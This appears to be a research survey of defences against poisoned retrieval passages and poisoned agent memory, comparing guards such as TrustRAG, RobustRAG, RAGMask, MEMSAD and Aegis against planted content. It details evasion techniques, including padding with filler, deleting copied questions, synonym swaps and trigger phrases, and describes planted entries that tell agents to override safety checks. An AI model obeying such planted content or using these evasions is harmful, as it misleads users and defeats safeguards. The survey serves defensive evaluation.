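Many retrieval guards catch nearly every planted passage in published tests, but modest edits can get most of those passages through. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) padded planted medical passages to normal length with meaningless filler, which raised the share that one well-known guard missed from zero to 82.7%. A different kind of guard has the language model answer from each passage separately and then compares the answers. Length and wording affect this guard much less, but it works only if useful passages outnumber planted ones.

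### Perplexity and clustering

A perplexity guard removes passages that a language model predicts unusually poorly. It catches text that an algorithm has optimized to fool a retriever, because such text is close to gibberish, but it doesn't catch fluent text. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small, old language model. On Natural Questions, ordinary documents scored 143, and documents with text optimized against the retriever ANCE scored 5,726. But documents with the user's question copied into them scored 119, and documents that a language model had rewritten to match the question scored 74. A threshold low enough to catch the rewritten documents would also remove a typical ordinary document.

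RAGuard, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, compares how predictable the halves of a passage are and checks the passage's similarity to the query. It removes the passage if any of three tests gives an extreme value.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines the retrieved passages as a group. Attackers often plant several passages for one question, and these tend to have similar embeddings because they make the same claim. In the first stage, called clean retrieval, the guard sorts the passages' embeddings into two clusters and looks for a suspiciously tight one. It also measures word overlap within the cluster to avoid discarding legitimate passages that share a cluster with a planted one. In the second stage, the language model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source seems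 more reliable.

A single planted passage has nothing to cluster with, so the first stage passes it to the second. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. With one planted passage per question, the attack succeeded 73% of the time without a guard, 50% with the first stage alone and 9% with both stages. With two planted passages, the first stage alone cut the success rate from 93% to 2%.

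The second stage depends heavily on the model's own knowledge. When an attacker planted five passages and the search returned five, the guarded system still answered 83% of the questions correctly. Few if any genuine passages can have remained, so most of the correct answers probably came from what the model had learned in training. That knowledge wouldn't help with questions about recent events or a company's private documents, which are common reasons to use retrieval.

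### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two guards that change how the retriever scores documents. One of them, RAGPart, uses dilution as a defence. It splits each document into N fragments, embeds each fragment separately, and averages the vectors in each combination of k fragments. With five fragments and combinations of three, each document gets ten averaged vectors, each stored in a separate search index. The system searches all ten indexes and keeps the documents that appear most often in the results.

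Suppose the attacker's added text reaches two of the five fragments. The number of combinations with at least one affected fragment is

$$\binom{5}{3} - \binom{3}{3} = 9$$

but the number with both is only

$$\binom{5}{3} - \binom{3}{3} - 2\binom{3}{2} = 3$$

The analysis assumes that averaging neutralizes one affected fragment but not two, in which case seven of the ten vectors are safe. A safe majority also doesn't guarantee protection when the system returns several documents, because a planted document can reach the results by ranking fourth or fifth in many of the searches.

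RAGPart works better when it embeds the fragments before combining them. When the researchers joined the fragments' text and then embedded it, the added text kept most of its influence. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions and documents, their strongest attack still succeeded 57–77% of the time, depending on the retriever, compared with 4–14% with RAGPart.

RAGMask works at query time. It retrieves more documents than it needs, hides one short stretch of a document at a time, and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by at least a set amount δ, RAGMask deletes that stretch:

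$$s(q,d) - s(q,d_{\text{masked}}) \ge \delta$$

It then reranks the trimmed documents and returns the best ones. A document retrieved only because of a few added words should lose its place without them.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both guards with four retrievers. They took irrelevant documents and made them retrievable in four ways, of which rewriting by a language model was generally the hardest to stop. An attack counted as successful if the retriever returned at least one altered document, whatever the language model would have done with it. The table averages the published results over the four retrievers, with RAGPart using five fragments in combinations of three:

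| Measure | No guard | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest document found, Natural Questions | 74.0% | 49.3% | 60.8% |
| Honest document found, FiQA | 58.5% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Rewritten document found, Natural Questions | 80.3% | 5.3% | 6.8% |
| Rewritten document found, FiQA | 89.5% | 8.8% | 6.0% |

Both guards stopped most attacks, but they also substantially harmed searches for honest documents. RAGPart lost a third of the successful ones, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a minimal drop. No single configuration produced all four figures in the RAGMask column, because the searches for honest documents hid one token at a time and the attack tests hid ten.

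### Does masking remove honest evidence?

RAGMask's rule treats text that matters to the similarity score the same way whether an attacker added it or it is the one sentence that answers the question. With the earlier toy numbers, and the query in place of the filter's reference, a passage whose relevant sentence makes up a tenth of the text scores 0.19, and 0.10 without that sentence. The drop of 0.09 exceeds a δ of 0.05, so RAGMask would delete the answer. Removing a sentence from a passage that is equally relevant throughout would barely lower its score.

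No published test compares the two kinds of honest passage directly, but the effect of δ on FiQA fits this account. These figures are for masks of ten tokens:

| δ | Honest document found | Rewritten document found |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |

A strict setting protects well but lowers legitimate retrieval by eight points, while a setting with no such loss lets about half the attacks through. In the last row, a δ of 0.5 should delete almost nothing, yet the attack succeeded far less often than without a guard. Something other than masking may therefore account for part of the protection in this table.

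Neither guard is designed to catch a false document that is relevant without added text. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that places Mount Everest in Spain, which is as close to a question about Everest's location as a true document would be. They argue that only a check at the answering stage can deal with such a document.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, introduced by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, has the language model answer the question once for each retrieved passage. In one version, a program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages.

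One planted passage can add at most one to any keyword's count. By default, if all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. A false name that appears only in the planted passage's answer is therefore discarded, however long or persuasive the passage is. The attacker can still get a keyword kept if the answer from one other passage also contains it. Xiang and colleagues certify a question only after checking that the final answer is correct for every set of keywords the attacker could produce.

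With one planted passage in ten, this version of RobustRAG had a certified accuracy of 38% on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news. That figure is a lower bound on its accuracy under such an attack. Without an attack, its accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% for an ordinary system, which has no certified accuracy. Across all the tests, two actual attacks never succeeded more than 15% of the time.

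The guarantee covers any wording and any length because it depends only on how many passages are planted, so an attacker can defeat it by planting more. Zhou and colleagues ran RobustRAG on Natural Questions and found that the attack success rate rose from 27% with one planted passage per question to 83% with five. A long planted document might also get several votes if the system splits it into chunks and retrieves more than one. Answering from each passage separately is slow, too. RobustRAG took about 12 times as long as an unguarded system, compared with about twice as long for TrustRAG.

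### Ten guards on the same passages

The developers of these guards tested them on different attacks and datasets, so their results don't show which guard is best. Kumar and Sahaym tested ten guards on the same passages. Seven are published methods, including a perplexity threshold, RAGuard and TrustRAG's first stage. The other three are a learned scorer that Kumar and Sahaym built, set to three different thresholds. They used four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents each: general knowledge, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Each combination of collection and attack had 40 evaluation questions, with ten retrieved passages per question.

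On medical text, RAGuard, TrustRAG's first stage and the learned scorer caught every planted passage, and so did a test that only counted words. The planted passages had a median length of 42 words, and all of them fell outside the collection's normal length range, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 1.000 with no false positives. A guard that scores perfectly on this data may therefore be detecting only length.

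A low miss rate could also come with many false positives. On the financial documents, TrustRAG's first stage missed 0.9% of the planted passages but removed 66.5% of the harmless ones.

### Ranking and threshold

Kumar and Sahaym then padded the planted medical passages to normal length, using sentences from harmless documents with the words shuffled. The learned scorer had missed none of them before padding, but it now missed 98.6% at its deployed threshold, even though its AUROC was still 0.953. Of the planted passages, 94% reached the language model's context.

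Padding pushed nearly all the planted passages' scores below the threshold, but most still scored higher than most harmless passages, and AUROC measures only this ranking. The scorer flagged no harmless passages at that threshold, so the threshold could be lowered. At a threshold that flags 5% of harmless passages, the miss rate was 32.1%. Lowering the threshold also restored detection for the Falcon-Mamba probe.

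Moving the threshold only partly repairs the guard. Even at a 5% false positive rate, about a third of the planted passages got through, and a system that retrieves ten harmless passages per question would lose one every two questions on average. The defender also has to know that the threshold needs moving. Adding a rule based on the scores of known harmless passages lowered the miss rate on passages padded with coherent text only from 98.3% to 75.0%, and raised the false positive rate by 1.47 percentage points.

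The planted medical passages also contained the user's question word for word. In tests where the researchers removed the question as well as correcting the length, the learned scorer's AUROC dropped to 0.503. That is no better than chance, so no threshold could help. However, the retriever returned only 18% of these passages, because the rest were no longer close enough to the query. The scorer missed all the retrieved passages, so the attacker's overall success rate was 18%.

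The learned scorer failed largely because it had learned to treat short passages as suspicious. In a separate set of runs, removing its length feature reduced the share of passages padded with shuffled words that it missed from 98.8% to 2.6%. A different type of classifier with the same features, including length, missed none. The failure therefore came from this scorer's training and was not an unavoidable effect of padding, but a developer who looked only at the original results would have had no reason to suspect it.

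### Was it the length or the content?

Padding changes both the length and the content of a passage. To separate these effects, Kumar and Sahaym compared three fillers of the same length: coherent sentences from harmless documents, the same sentences with their words shuffled, and invented words. The table shows the share of planted medical passages that each guard missed. RAGDefender is another guard that clusters passages.

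| Guard | No filler | Coherent prose | Shuffled words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RAGuard | 0.0% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RAGDefender | 0.0% | 40.5% | 15.1% | 0.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| Learned scorer | 0.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

Coherent prose weakened the perplexity threshold and RAGuard, but shuffled words made the planted passages easier to catch. Perplexity comes from an average over tokens:

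$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to token i. Fluent filler lowers this average and gibberish raises it. The failure on coherent prose is therefore dilution, just as with a mean-pooled embedding, and has little to do with length as such. An earlier draft of the study had presented it as an effect of length, and the researchers withdrew that claim after the test with shuffled words.

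TrustRAG's first stage and the learned scorer failed with all three fillers, so coherent content can't be the cause. The length feature explains most of the learned scorer's failure. Dilution may still be involved in TrustRAG's, because meaningless words also change an embedding. In the toy model, two identical passages have a similarity of 1. If three-quarters of each is replaced with different filler, and all unrelated parts have a similarity of 0.1, the passages' similarity falls to 0.24 and they no longer form a tight cluster.

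The miss rate alone isn't enough to evaluate a guard, because it doesn't count the harmless passages the guard removes. With coherent filler, RAGDefender's false-positive rate rose from 5.5% to 59.9%, and it removed a larger share of the harmless passages than of the planted ones.

### The copied question

Length gave away planted passages only in some collections, but in much of the literature they also contain a copy of the target question, which is another giveaway. The released code of PoisonedRAG, the attack used to test most of these guards, puts the question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from the original passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else, and the retriever still returned 93% of them.

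RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. The miss rate at 5% false positives rose just as much, from 21.6% to 79.6%, so moving the threshold would not have helped. On the original passages, a trivial check for the copied question did better than RAGuard, with no misses and 2.5% false positives.

TrustRAG's first stage held up much better, with a miss rate of 7.0% after the deletion. It relies on the similarity between planted passages, and the five that PoisonedRAG plants per question are similar whether or not they include the question. With the original passages, however, nearly all of the top five results were planted, and when the researchers ran TrustRAG's released code on them, it returned no passages for 84 of 100 questions. This stops the attack but also leaves the language model without any retrieved text.

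The giveaway that matters depends on the collection. For the learned scorer, deleting the copied question raised the miss rate by 0.9 points on medical text and 42.1 points on financial text. Correcting the length raised it by 98.3 points on medical text and 1.4 points on financial text. A developer who ran only one of these tests on one collection could easily conclude that the guard was robust.

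Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. Eight verifiably used planted passages that contained the question. Five used passages with another giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length, and in one of these, word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 reported no false-positive rate at the deployment threshold. Only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC, so the more common fault is to report how many attacks a guard stops but not how many legitimate passages it removes.

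### How far the comparison applies

The study is small, with 40 evaluation questions per combination of collection and attack, and its collections are far smaller than the millions of documents common in this research. The researchers set several thresholds at the 99th percentile of scores from at most 200 harmless passages, which is the second-highest score. They wrote their own versions of the seven published guards and ran the released code only for TrustRAG and RAGDefender. On Natural Questions, the released code for those two guards gave results similar to those of the researchers' versions.

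The main tests used one retriever and no reranker. A reranker might well have pushed down passages full of shuffled words, so the figure of 94% reaching the context applies to a simple system. On the other hand, most of the tests used attacks that were not adapted to the guard. When the researchers tuned an attack against their own scorer on Natural Questions, 97.7% of the retrieved planted passages got past it. The same passages raised RAGuard's miss rate from 16.2% to 89.7%, although the researchers had not tuned them against RAGuard.

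### Errors that guards introduce

A guard can also cause wrong answers that the unguarded system would not have given. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) recorded four answers to each question, with and without planted passages and with and without a guard. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Their main answering model was Llama 3 8B. The guards were adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, so the results may not exactly match those of the originals.

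Without a guard, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses in the HotpotQA test with the fewest planted passages. TrustRAG removed it from 20 responses but added it to 20 others, so the total was still 60. The adapted RobustRAG removed it from 15 and added it to 15 others, which also left the total unchanged. Counting only the prevented attacks would have shown an improvement for both guards.

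That count treats any mention of the attacker's answer as a successful attack, even in a response that rejects it. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed TrustRAG responses and confirmed 16 of the 20 prevented attacks but only 6 of the 20 new ones. The other 14 new cases mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. So TrustRAG helped, but about one new error appeared for every three it prevented.

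Which guard did better depended on the scoring rule. On Natural Questions with the fewest planted passages, the attacker's answer appeared in 46 responses with TrustRAG and 42 with RobustRAG. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer, the counts were 7 for TrustRAG and 20 for RobustRAG. By the same measure, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

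The number of planted passages also mattered. One detector looks for an unusual gap between the passages' retrieval scores. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with few planted passages and none of 96 when there were five times as many. A single planted passage stands out from its neighbours, but the gap disappears when planted passages fill the results. By contrast, TrustRAG's first stage misses a lone planted passage.

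TrustRAG's effect on answers when nobody is attacking is still unclear. Zhou and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy on clean Natural Questions from 71% to 82% with Llama 3.1 8B. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure the same effect on 200 clean questions per dataset, but their automated grading was inconclusive for 139 of the TrustRAG responses on Natural Questions and 147 on HotpotQA, compared with 66 and 80 without the guard.

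## Can similarity screening protect an agent's memory?

An agent's long-term memory is a document collection that the agent writes itself, partly from emails, web pages and tool outputs that other people control. Similarity screening catches some entries that attackers write to match users' queries, but false statements in ordinary language are harder to catch. In one test, a content screen accepted all 360 of these statements, and ranking entries by their source's trust level either had no effect or hid evidence the agent needed.

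### How one entry reaches many sessions

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes a cycle of reading and writing. Before session t, the agent uses the user's request x<sub>t</sub> to retrieve some context c<sub>t</sub> from the memory left by the previous session. After the session, it updates the memory from the session's record τ<sub>t</sub>:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

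Here ρ is the retrieval step, often a search for the entries whose embeddings are closest to the request. U is the writing step, which may extract facts or merge entries. The record includes tool results, so text from a web page can enter memory in one session and influence the next. The agent then writes a record of that session too, so the effects can accumulate.

Agents differ in what they save and how they recall it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei Canada and the University of Waterloo, describes four occasions when an agent may write to memory. It may do so when a text explicitly tells it to, when its standing instructions say to keep anything relevant, when it condenses a long history, or when it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. The study compared two agent systems: HERMES, which copies its memory into the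 prompt at the start of every session, and OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Once a planted instruction had been stored, it influenced a related later session in 64.7% of cases for HERMES and 17.4% for OpenClaw.

Even an entry that the agent rarely retrieves gets many chances. Gowda assumes that each query has an independent probability r of retrieving a planted entry. With q queries per session, the probability that this happens at least once in N sessions is

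$$P = 1 - (1-r)^{Nq}$$

If r is 0.14 and there are five queries per session, P reaches 95% after four sessions. Real queries aren't independent, though. An entry about travel bookings may come up for nearly every travel question and no others, so a user who never asks about travel would be safe from it. Retrieving an entry also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on it. In Gowda's test of an agent with five tools, the attack with the 14% retrieval rate produced no harmful tool calls in 50 queries.

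### Checks at writing, retrieval and action

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) sorts memory defences by when they act. A write-time check screens content before the agent stores it, for instance by scanning the text, verifying its source or scoring how unusual it is. A read-time check filters or reorders what a search returns. An act-time check examines a memory just before it affects a decision. Spider-Sense inspects recalled plans at roughly this last point.

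A write-time check can examine the whole original message and its sender, but it runs only once per item, and anything it misses stays in memory. A read-time check runs at every search, so it has more chances to catch a harmful item. But it may have only a short extracted note to examine, and it can repeat the same mistake each time that note is retrieved.

### Closeness to queries as a warning sign

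Gowda's own defence, MEMSAD, is the write-time check mentioned earlier that flags entries unusually close to recent queries. For a new entry c and a history H of recent queries, the anomaly score is

$$s(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{q \in H}\cos(c,q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q \in H}\cos(c,q)$$

The maximum detects entries aimed at one query, and the average detects those aimed at many. MEMSAD sets its threshold by scoring a sample of harmless entries, 50 in the main test, and taking the mean score plus two standard deviations. It rejects any entry that scores above this threshold.

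Gowda tested it on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries against three published attacks. AgentPoison writes to the memory directly, MINJA works through ordinary queries to the agent, and InjecMEM needs only one interaction. The last column shows a simpler baseline that compares entries with 16 fixed texts.

| Attack | Caught by MEMSAD | MEMSAD's AUROC | Caught by the 16-text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
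| AgentPoison | 0% | 0.870 | 100% |
| MINJA | 40% | 0.914 | 7% |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 0.816 | 60% |

MEMSAD flagged no harmless entries in this test and the baseline flagged 1%. The test used only 10 planted entries for MINJA and 15 for InjecMEM, so 40% means four entries and 20% means three. On another set of five MINJA entries, MEMSAD caught four.

The AgentPoison results show the same split between ranking and threshold as the results for the padded medical passages that defeated a retrieval guard. AgentPoison's entries become very similar to a query only when the query contains a secret trigger phrase. MEMSAD caught all of them when its query history included triggered queries, but a defender can't count on having seen the trigger.

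The threshold also depends on ordinary queries. In a separate test, MEMSAD flagged 9–14% of harmless entries when the query history came from the right domain, and more than 95% when the queries were random or came from another domain. For MINJA and InjecMEM, the AUROC was the same whichever queries were used.

MEMSAD comes with a mathematical guarantee. If a detector's score rises and falls with similarity to the query, any small continuous change to an entry's embedding that lowers the score also lowers the similarity that gets the entry retrieved. The guarantee holds exactly when the score uses only the maximum similarity. A weaker version holds for the combined score, under an extra assumption.

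Gowda also found that the guarantee doesn't help against synonym substitution. Replacing four or five words per entry with synonyms got 80–100% of the planted entries past MEMSAD without reducing how often the agent retrieved them. Gowda attributes this to word changes being discrete jumps, which the theorem doesn't cover, and to synonyms barely changing the embeddings many models produce. There may also be a simpler reason. Similarity fell by 0.01 to 0.02, and a drop that small can take an entry below the detection threshold while leaving it among the top five results, where the agent still retrieves it. An extended version of MEMSAD, which also checks character patterns, caught 40% of the reworded InjecMEM entries, while the original caught none.

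### Sixteen probe texts, and the missing test of padding

The baseline is the closest of these methods to an ordinary similarity filter. It averages an entry's cosine similarity to 16 probe texts on eight subtopics and flags the entry if the average exceeds 0.19. Averaging can hide a close match to a single probe. An entry with a similarity of 0.8 to one probe and 0.05 to the other 15 would average about 0.10 and pass, whereas the Stable Diffusion filter would compare each similarity with its own threshold. This may be why the baseline caught very few MINJA entries but every AgentPoison entry, since AgentPoison aims for the middle of a group of queries.

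Gowda reports that a combination of MEMSAD, this baseline and a watermark caught every planted entry with no false positives. Without the watermark, MEMSAD and the baseline could together have caught at most 47% of the MINJA entries in the main test. The system adds the watermark to legitimate entries as it writes them, so the watermark fails if the agent automatically stores an attacker's text through the same route.

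Gowda's tests varied the size of the memory, the number of planted entries, the embedding model, the calibration queries and the wording, but none varied the length of an entry or surrounded harmful text with harmless text. In that paper, "dilution" means competition from other entries. Enlarging the memory from 200 to 1,000 entries cut MINJA's retrieval rate from 65% to 14% but left AgentPoison's at 100%. By the averaging formula, padding an entry should lower both its anomaly score and its similarity to the target query. Nobody seems to have measured which of the two would fall below its threshold first.

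Having GPT-4o-mini read and judge each entry worked better on this data. It caught all the planted entries and flagged none of the harmless ones. But the planted entries contained blatant commands, such as orders to override safety checks, and an attacker doesn't have to write that way.

### False statements that contain nothing to detect

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested how Aegis, an open-source memory layer, handles planted entries that contain no commands. The results were unflattering to Aegis, which is made by Karunanidhi's own employer, Quantify Labs.

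The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark that places the evidence for each question among about 50 past chat sessions. Aegis stored each exchange as a separate memory, roughly 250 per question, and gave the 15 best matches to a language model. The model had to answer from those memories alone or say that it couldn't.

For 120 of the questions, another language model invented a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges stating it, reusing the question's key words. When the question was how many Spotify playlists the user had, for example, the planted exchanges gave 15 instead of the correct 20. The model wrote everything in a single pass, with no feedback from the retriever or the screen. The 360 false entries made up 1.2% of the collection and cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A false entry ranked first for every question, and false entries filled three of the 15 places in the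 retrieved context.

Aegis screens every entry before storing it. The screen checks the format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for suspicious instructions and sometimes uses a language model. It rejected none of the 360 false entries.

The screen is reasonably good at its intended job. It caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections (those hidden in content that an agent processes) and 74.1% of direct ones. Karunanidhi reports the 83.2% alongside a 1.5% false-positive rate on harmless sentences full of suspicious words, but the two figures come from different configurations. The full screen flagged 3.5% of those sentences, and the version that flagged 1.5% caught only 62% of the indirect injections. The detector for secrets caught all of these because the attacks contained strings that looked like credentials, while the rules for suspicious instructions caught none.

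No padding was necessary because there was no harmful signal to dilute. A sentence giving the wrong number of playlists looks just like one giving the right number, so scoring it alone would give a filter no better basis for flagging it. Karunanidhi argues that a better content filter would also fail, since telling a false statement from a true one generally requires outside information. Here that information is the user's actual playlist count, and if the screen already had it, the memory would be unnecessary.

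The argument applies less directly to MEMSAD, which measures closeness to queries instead of harmful content. The false entries were unusually close to the questions, so a detector like this might have flagged some of them if its history contained similar queries, but Karunanidhi didn't test one.

### Can trust in the source outweigh similarity?

Aegis has a second defence, which uses provenance, the recorded source of an entry. It gives the user's own conversations a trust value of 0.7 and web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents a value of 0. The ranking score adds weighted similarity, weighted trust and some smaller terms. If the smaller terms are equal, a trusted entry outranks an untrusted one as long as the untrusted entry's advantage in similarity is less than

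$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

where w<sub>t</sub> is the weight on trust and w<sub>s</sub> the weight on similarity. Aegis shipped with weights of 0.15 and 0.60, which give a margin of 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. By echoing the questions, the false entries had gained 0.32 in similarity over the genuine evidence. The defence therefore had almost no chance of working, and accuracy with it was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from 0.300 without it.

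Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust to 0.35 and lowered the weight on similarity to 0.45, which gave a margin of 0.544. Karunanidhi also built two more collections to separate untrustworthiness from falsehood. In one, about 19% of the entries were harmless but came from untrusted sources. In the other, no entries were false, but the evidence needed for the answers came from untrusted sources.

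| Collection | Weighting by source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No false entries | Off | 0.850 |
| False entries added | Off | 0.300 |
| False entries added | Shipped weights | 0.317 |
| False entries added | Raised weights | 0.475 |
| False entries and harmless untrusted ones | Off | 0.317 |
| False entries and harmless untrusted ones | Raised weights | 0.700 |
| Needed evidence untrusted, no false entries | Off | 0.858 |
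| Needed evidence untrusted, no false entries | Raised weights | 0.0417 |

Karunanidhi calls the 0.700 an upper bound. None of the harmless untrusted entries in that collection mattered to the questions, so pushing out untrusted entries removed distractions as well as falsehoods.

In the last collection, none of the needed evidence reached the model for any of the 120 questions. Suppose a trusted entry has a similarity of 0.5 to the question. An untrusted entry would need more than 0.5 + 0.544 = 1.044 to outrank it, and cosine similarity can't exceed 1. A long history on related subjects can easily fill all 15 places with such trusted entries, which excludes the evidence. The model mostly responded that it couldn't answer, which is safer than a false answer but no more useful. Someone could also hide true information from the agent just by getting the system to label its source as untrusted.

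Karunanidhi concludes that no weight on trust works for a score of this form with similarities like those measured, because a weight large enough to overcome an attacker's advantage in similarity also excludes genuine untrusted evidence. The experiment tried only two settings, so this conclusion rests more on the argument than on the data. A margin just above 0.32 would have beaten these particular false entries, but how much genuine untrusted evidence it excluded would depend on how many trusted entries lay within 0.32 of that evidence. An attacker could also gain more than 0.32 by tuning the wording.

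As an alternative, the paper proposes limiting how much of the retrieved context untrusted entries may fill, so that they don't dominate it but aren't excluded either. Karunanidhi hasn't built this. Any such limit also depends on correct labels, and the paper cites Yedidel Louck's argument that attackers can get untrusted content labeled as trusted, for example when an agent summarizes an untrusted page and stores the summary as its own. The paper's other results come from one memory system, one embedding model and one answering model.

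### The case for controls on writing

Dash and colleagues reached a similar view of content screening after a much broader test. They ran 3,240 attack cases on OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model, and tried four existing defences against prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with a detectable pattern, such as an explicit command, and 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experiences. It flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting three of the defences for memory poisoning improved results little overall.

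How readily an agent saves information made a larger difference. When a document presented false information as ordinary fact, HERMES stored it in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%. Multiplying these rates by the share of stored entries that later influenced the agent gives an overall success rate of about 27% for HERMES and 0.5% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute much of the gap in storage to HERMES's more permissive saving policy.

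The study therefore recommends controls on writing to memory, other than the kind of content screen that failed in Aegis. An agent should have precise rules about what it may store, keep outside content separate from the user's own words, record where each entry came from, and filter out untrusted material when it condenses a long history. The study didn't test any of these measures, and the two agents differ in more than their saving rules. Strict rules about sources may also bring back the problem in Karunanidhi's last collection, where the agent needed information from outside.

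Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built and tested controls of this kind. In their defence, AM-Sentry, a language model scores each candidate memory on criteria such as its source, whether it gives instructions and whether it contradicts other memories. A second check screens memories at retrieval. Without a defence, five agent designs stored about 98% of the malicious emails and calendar invitations. The strictest saving policy reduced this to an average of 15% with three of the four language models tested, but only to 77% with the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B. With the retrieval check added, the average rate at which attacks changed the agent's behaviour fell below 12% with the first three models and to 20% with Llama.

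Answer quality fell only slightly on a simulated work week. But Torres and colleagues chose the scoring weights by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence. Some of their malicious messages also included instructions for the agent, which are easier for a judge to notice than a wrong number of playlists.

Some memory failures involve no false entry. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models, changing which genuine experiences an agent kept, or only the order in which it merged them into memory. Either change could lead to bad decisions later. In such cases, a screen that judges entries one at a time has nothing to reject.

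### What the defences cost when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so Bhowmik measured four defences on harmless conversations only. Bhowmik used the first 150 turns of five long conversations, with 255 questions, and ran every condition three times. For the defences, Bhowmik wrote minimal versions of published ideas instead of using other developers' products.

| Defence | Items blocked or withheld | Extra tokens |
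|---|---|---|
| Rules for suspicious phrases | 0% of turns | 0% |
| Source check | 0% of turns | 0% |
| Language model judging each new turn | 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| Language model judging each retrieved memory | 2.2% of memories | 3.0% |

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, but the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points because the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 points. The third defence is a form of anomaly detection, but it analyses the text without computing a similarity score, so these results don't show how MEMSAD affects accuracy.

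Much of what the read-time check did also didn't show up in accuracy. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of the questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, a review found grounds for suspicion in only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, though withholding them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. The check's input included neither the question nor the conversation that the memory came from, and Bhowmik suggests supplying both.

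Small differences in such tests are easy to misread. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the write-time language model, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit because blocking one turn changes the memories that the agent extracts from later turns. Accuracy on one conversation differed by nine points between the runs with and without the source check, even though the check never blocked anything. An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the read-time check, but about two-thirds of that loss arose because the runs with the check accidentally used a different language model.

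The source check didn't reduce performance because the conversations didn't record where each turn came from, so the check treated every turn as the user's own. In Karunanidhi's last collection, weighting by source eliminated nearly all the correct answers. The effect of a provenance defence on performance in practice depends on how much of the information an agent needs arrives through untrusted channels, and neither study measured that share in a deployed agent.

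## What can still pass when every piece is scored?

Scoring a text in chunks stops harmless text from hiding a passage that is harmful on its own, but some content is harmful only in combination. For example, a letter might name a patient in one paragraph and mention a diagnosis in another, with a page of small talk in between. Neither paragraph reveals anything private alone, and a filter that scores them separately cannot detect that they describe the same person.

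### Why separate scores aren't enough

Call the paragraph with the name A and the one with the diagnosis B. With max-pooling, the filter flags a text if any chunk scores above the threshold t. Suppose it correctly passes a harmless letter that contains A and a harmless article that contains B. Then neither score exceeds t, so

$$\max(s_A, s_B) \le t$$

and the filter must also pass a letter that contains both. Any threshold low enough to catch that letter would also flag the harmless letter or the harmless article.

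Adding the scores helps only a little. If A and B each score 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, their total of 0.6 flags the letter, but a letter that names two people and mentions no illness could get the same total. Separate scores for names and medical details would fix that case but would still flag a newsletter that names its editor and carries an article about diabetes. A detector has to read the paragraphs together to tell the newsletter from the letter.

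According to *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), readers usually infer sensitive attributes from cues spread across a text rather than from isolated identifiers. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) tests whether detectors can find such cues in 5,000 synthetic messages. In one example, a guest asks an accommodation provider for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and a list of carbohydrate amounts, which together suggest diabetes.

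Cues qualified based on an attacker language model's confidence in the private fact. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (certainty), this confidence had to stay below 0.45 for each cue alone and reach at least 0.50 for the whole group. Three standard tools for tagging personal information found less than 1% of the cues the sender wanted to hide, partly because the tools are designed to look for explicit identifiers such as names and addresses.

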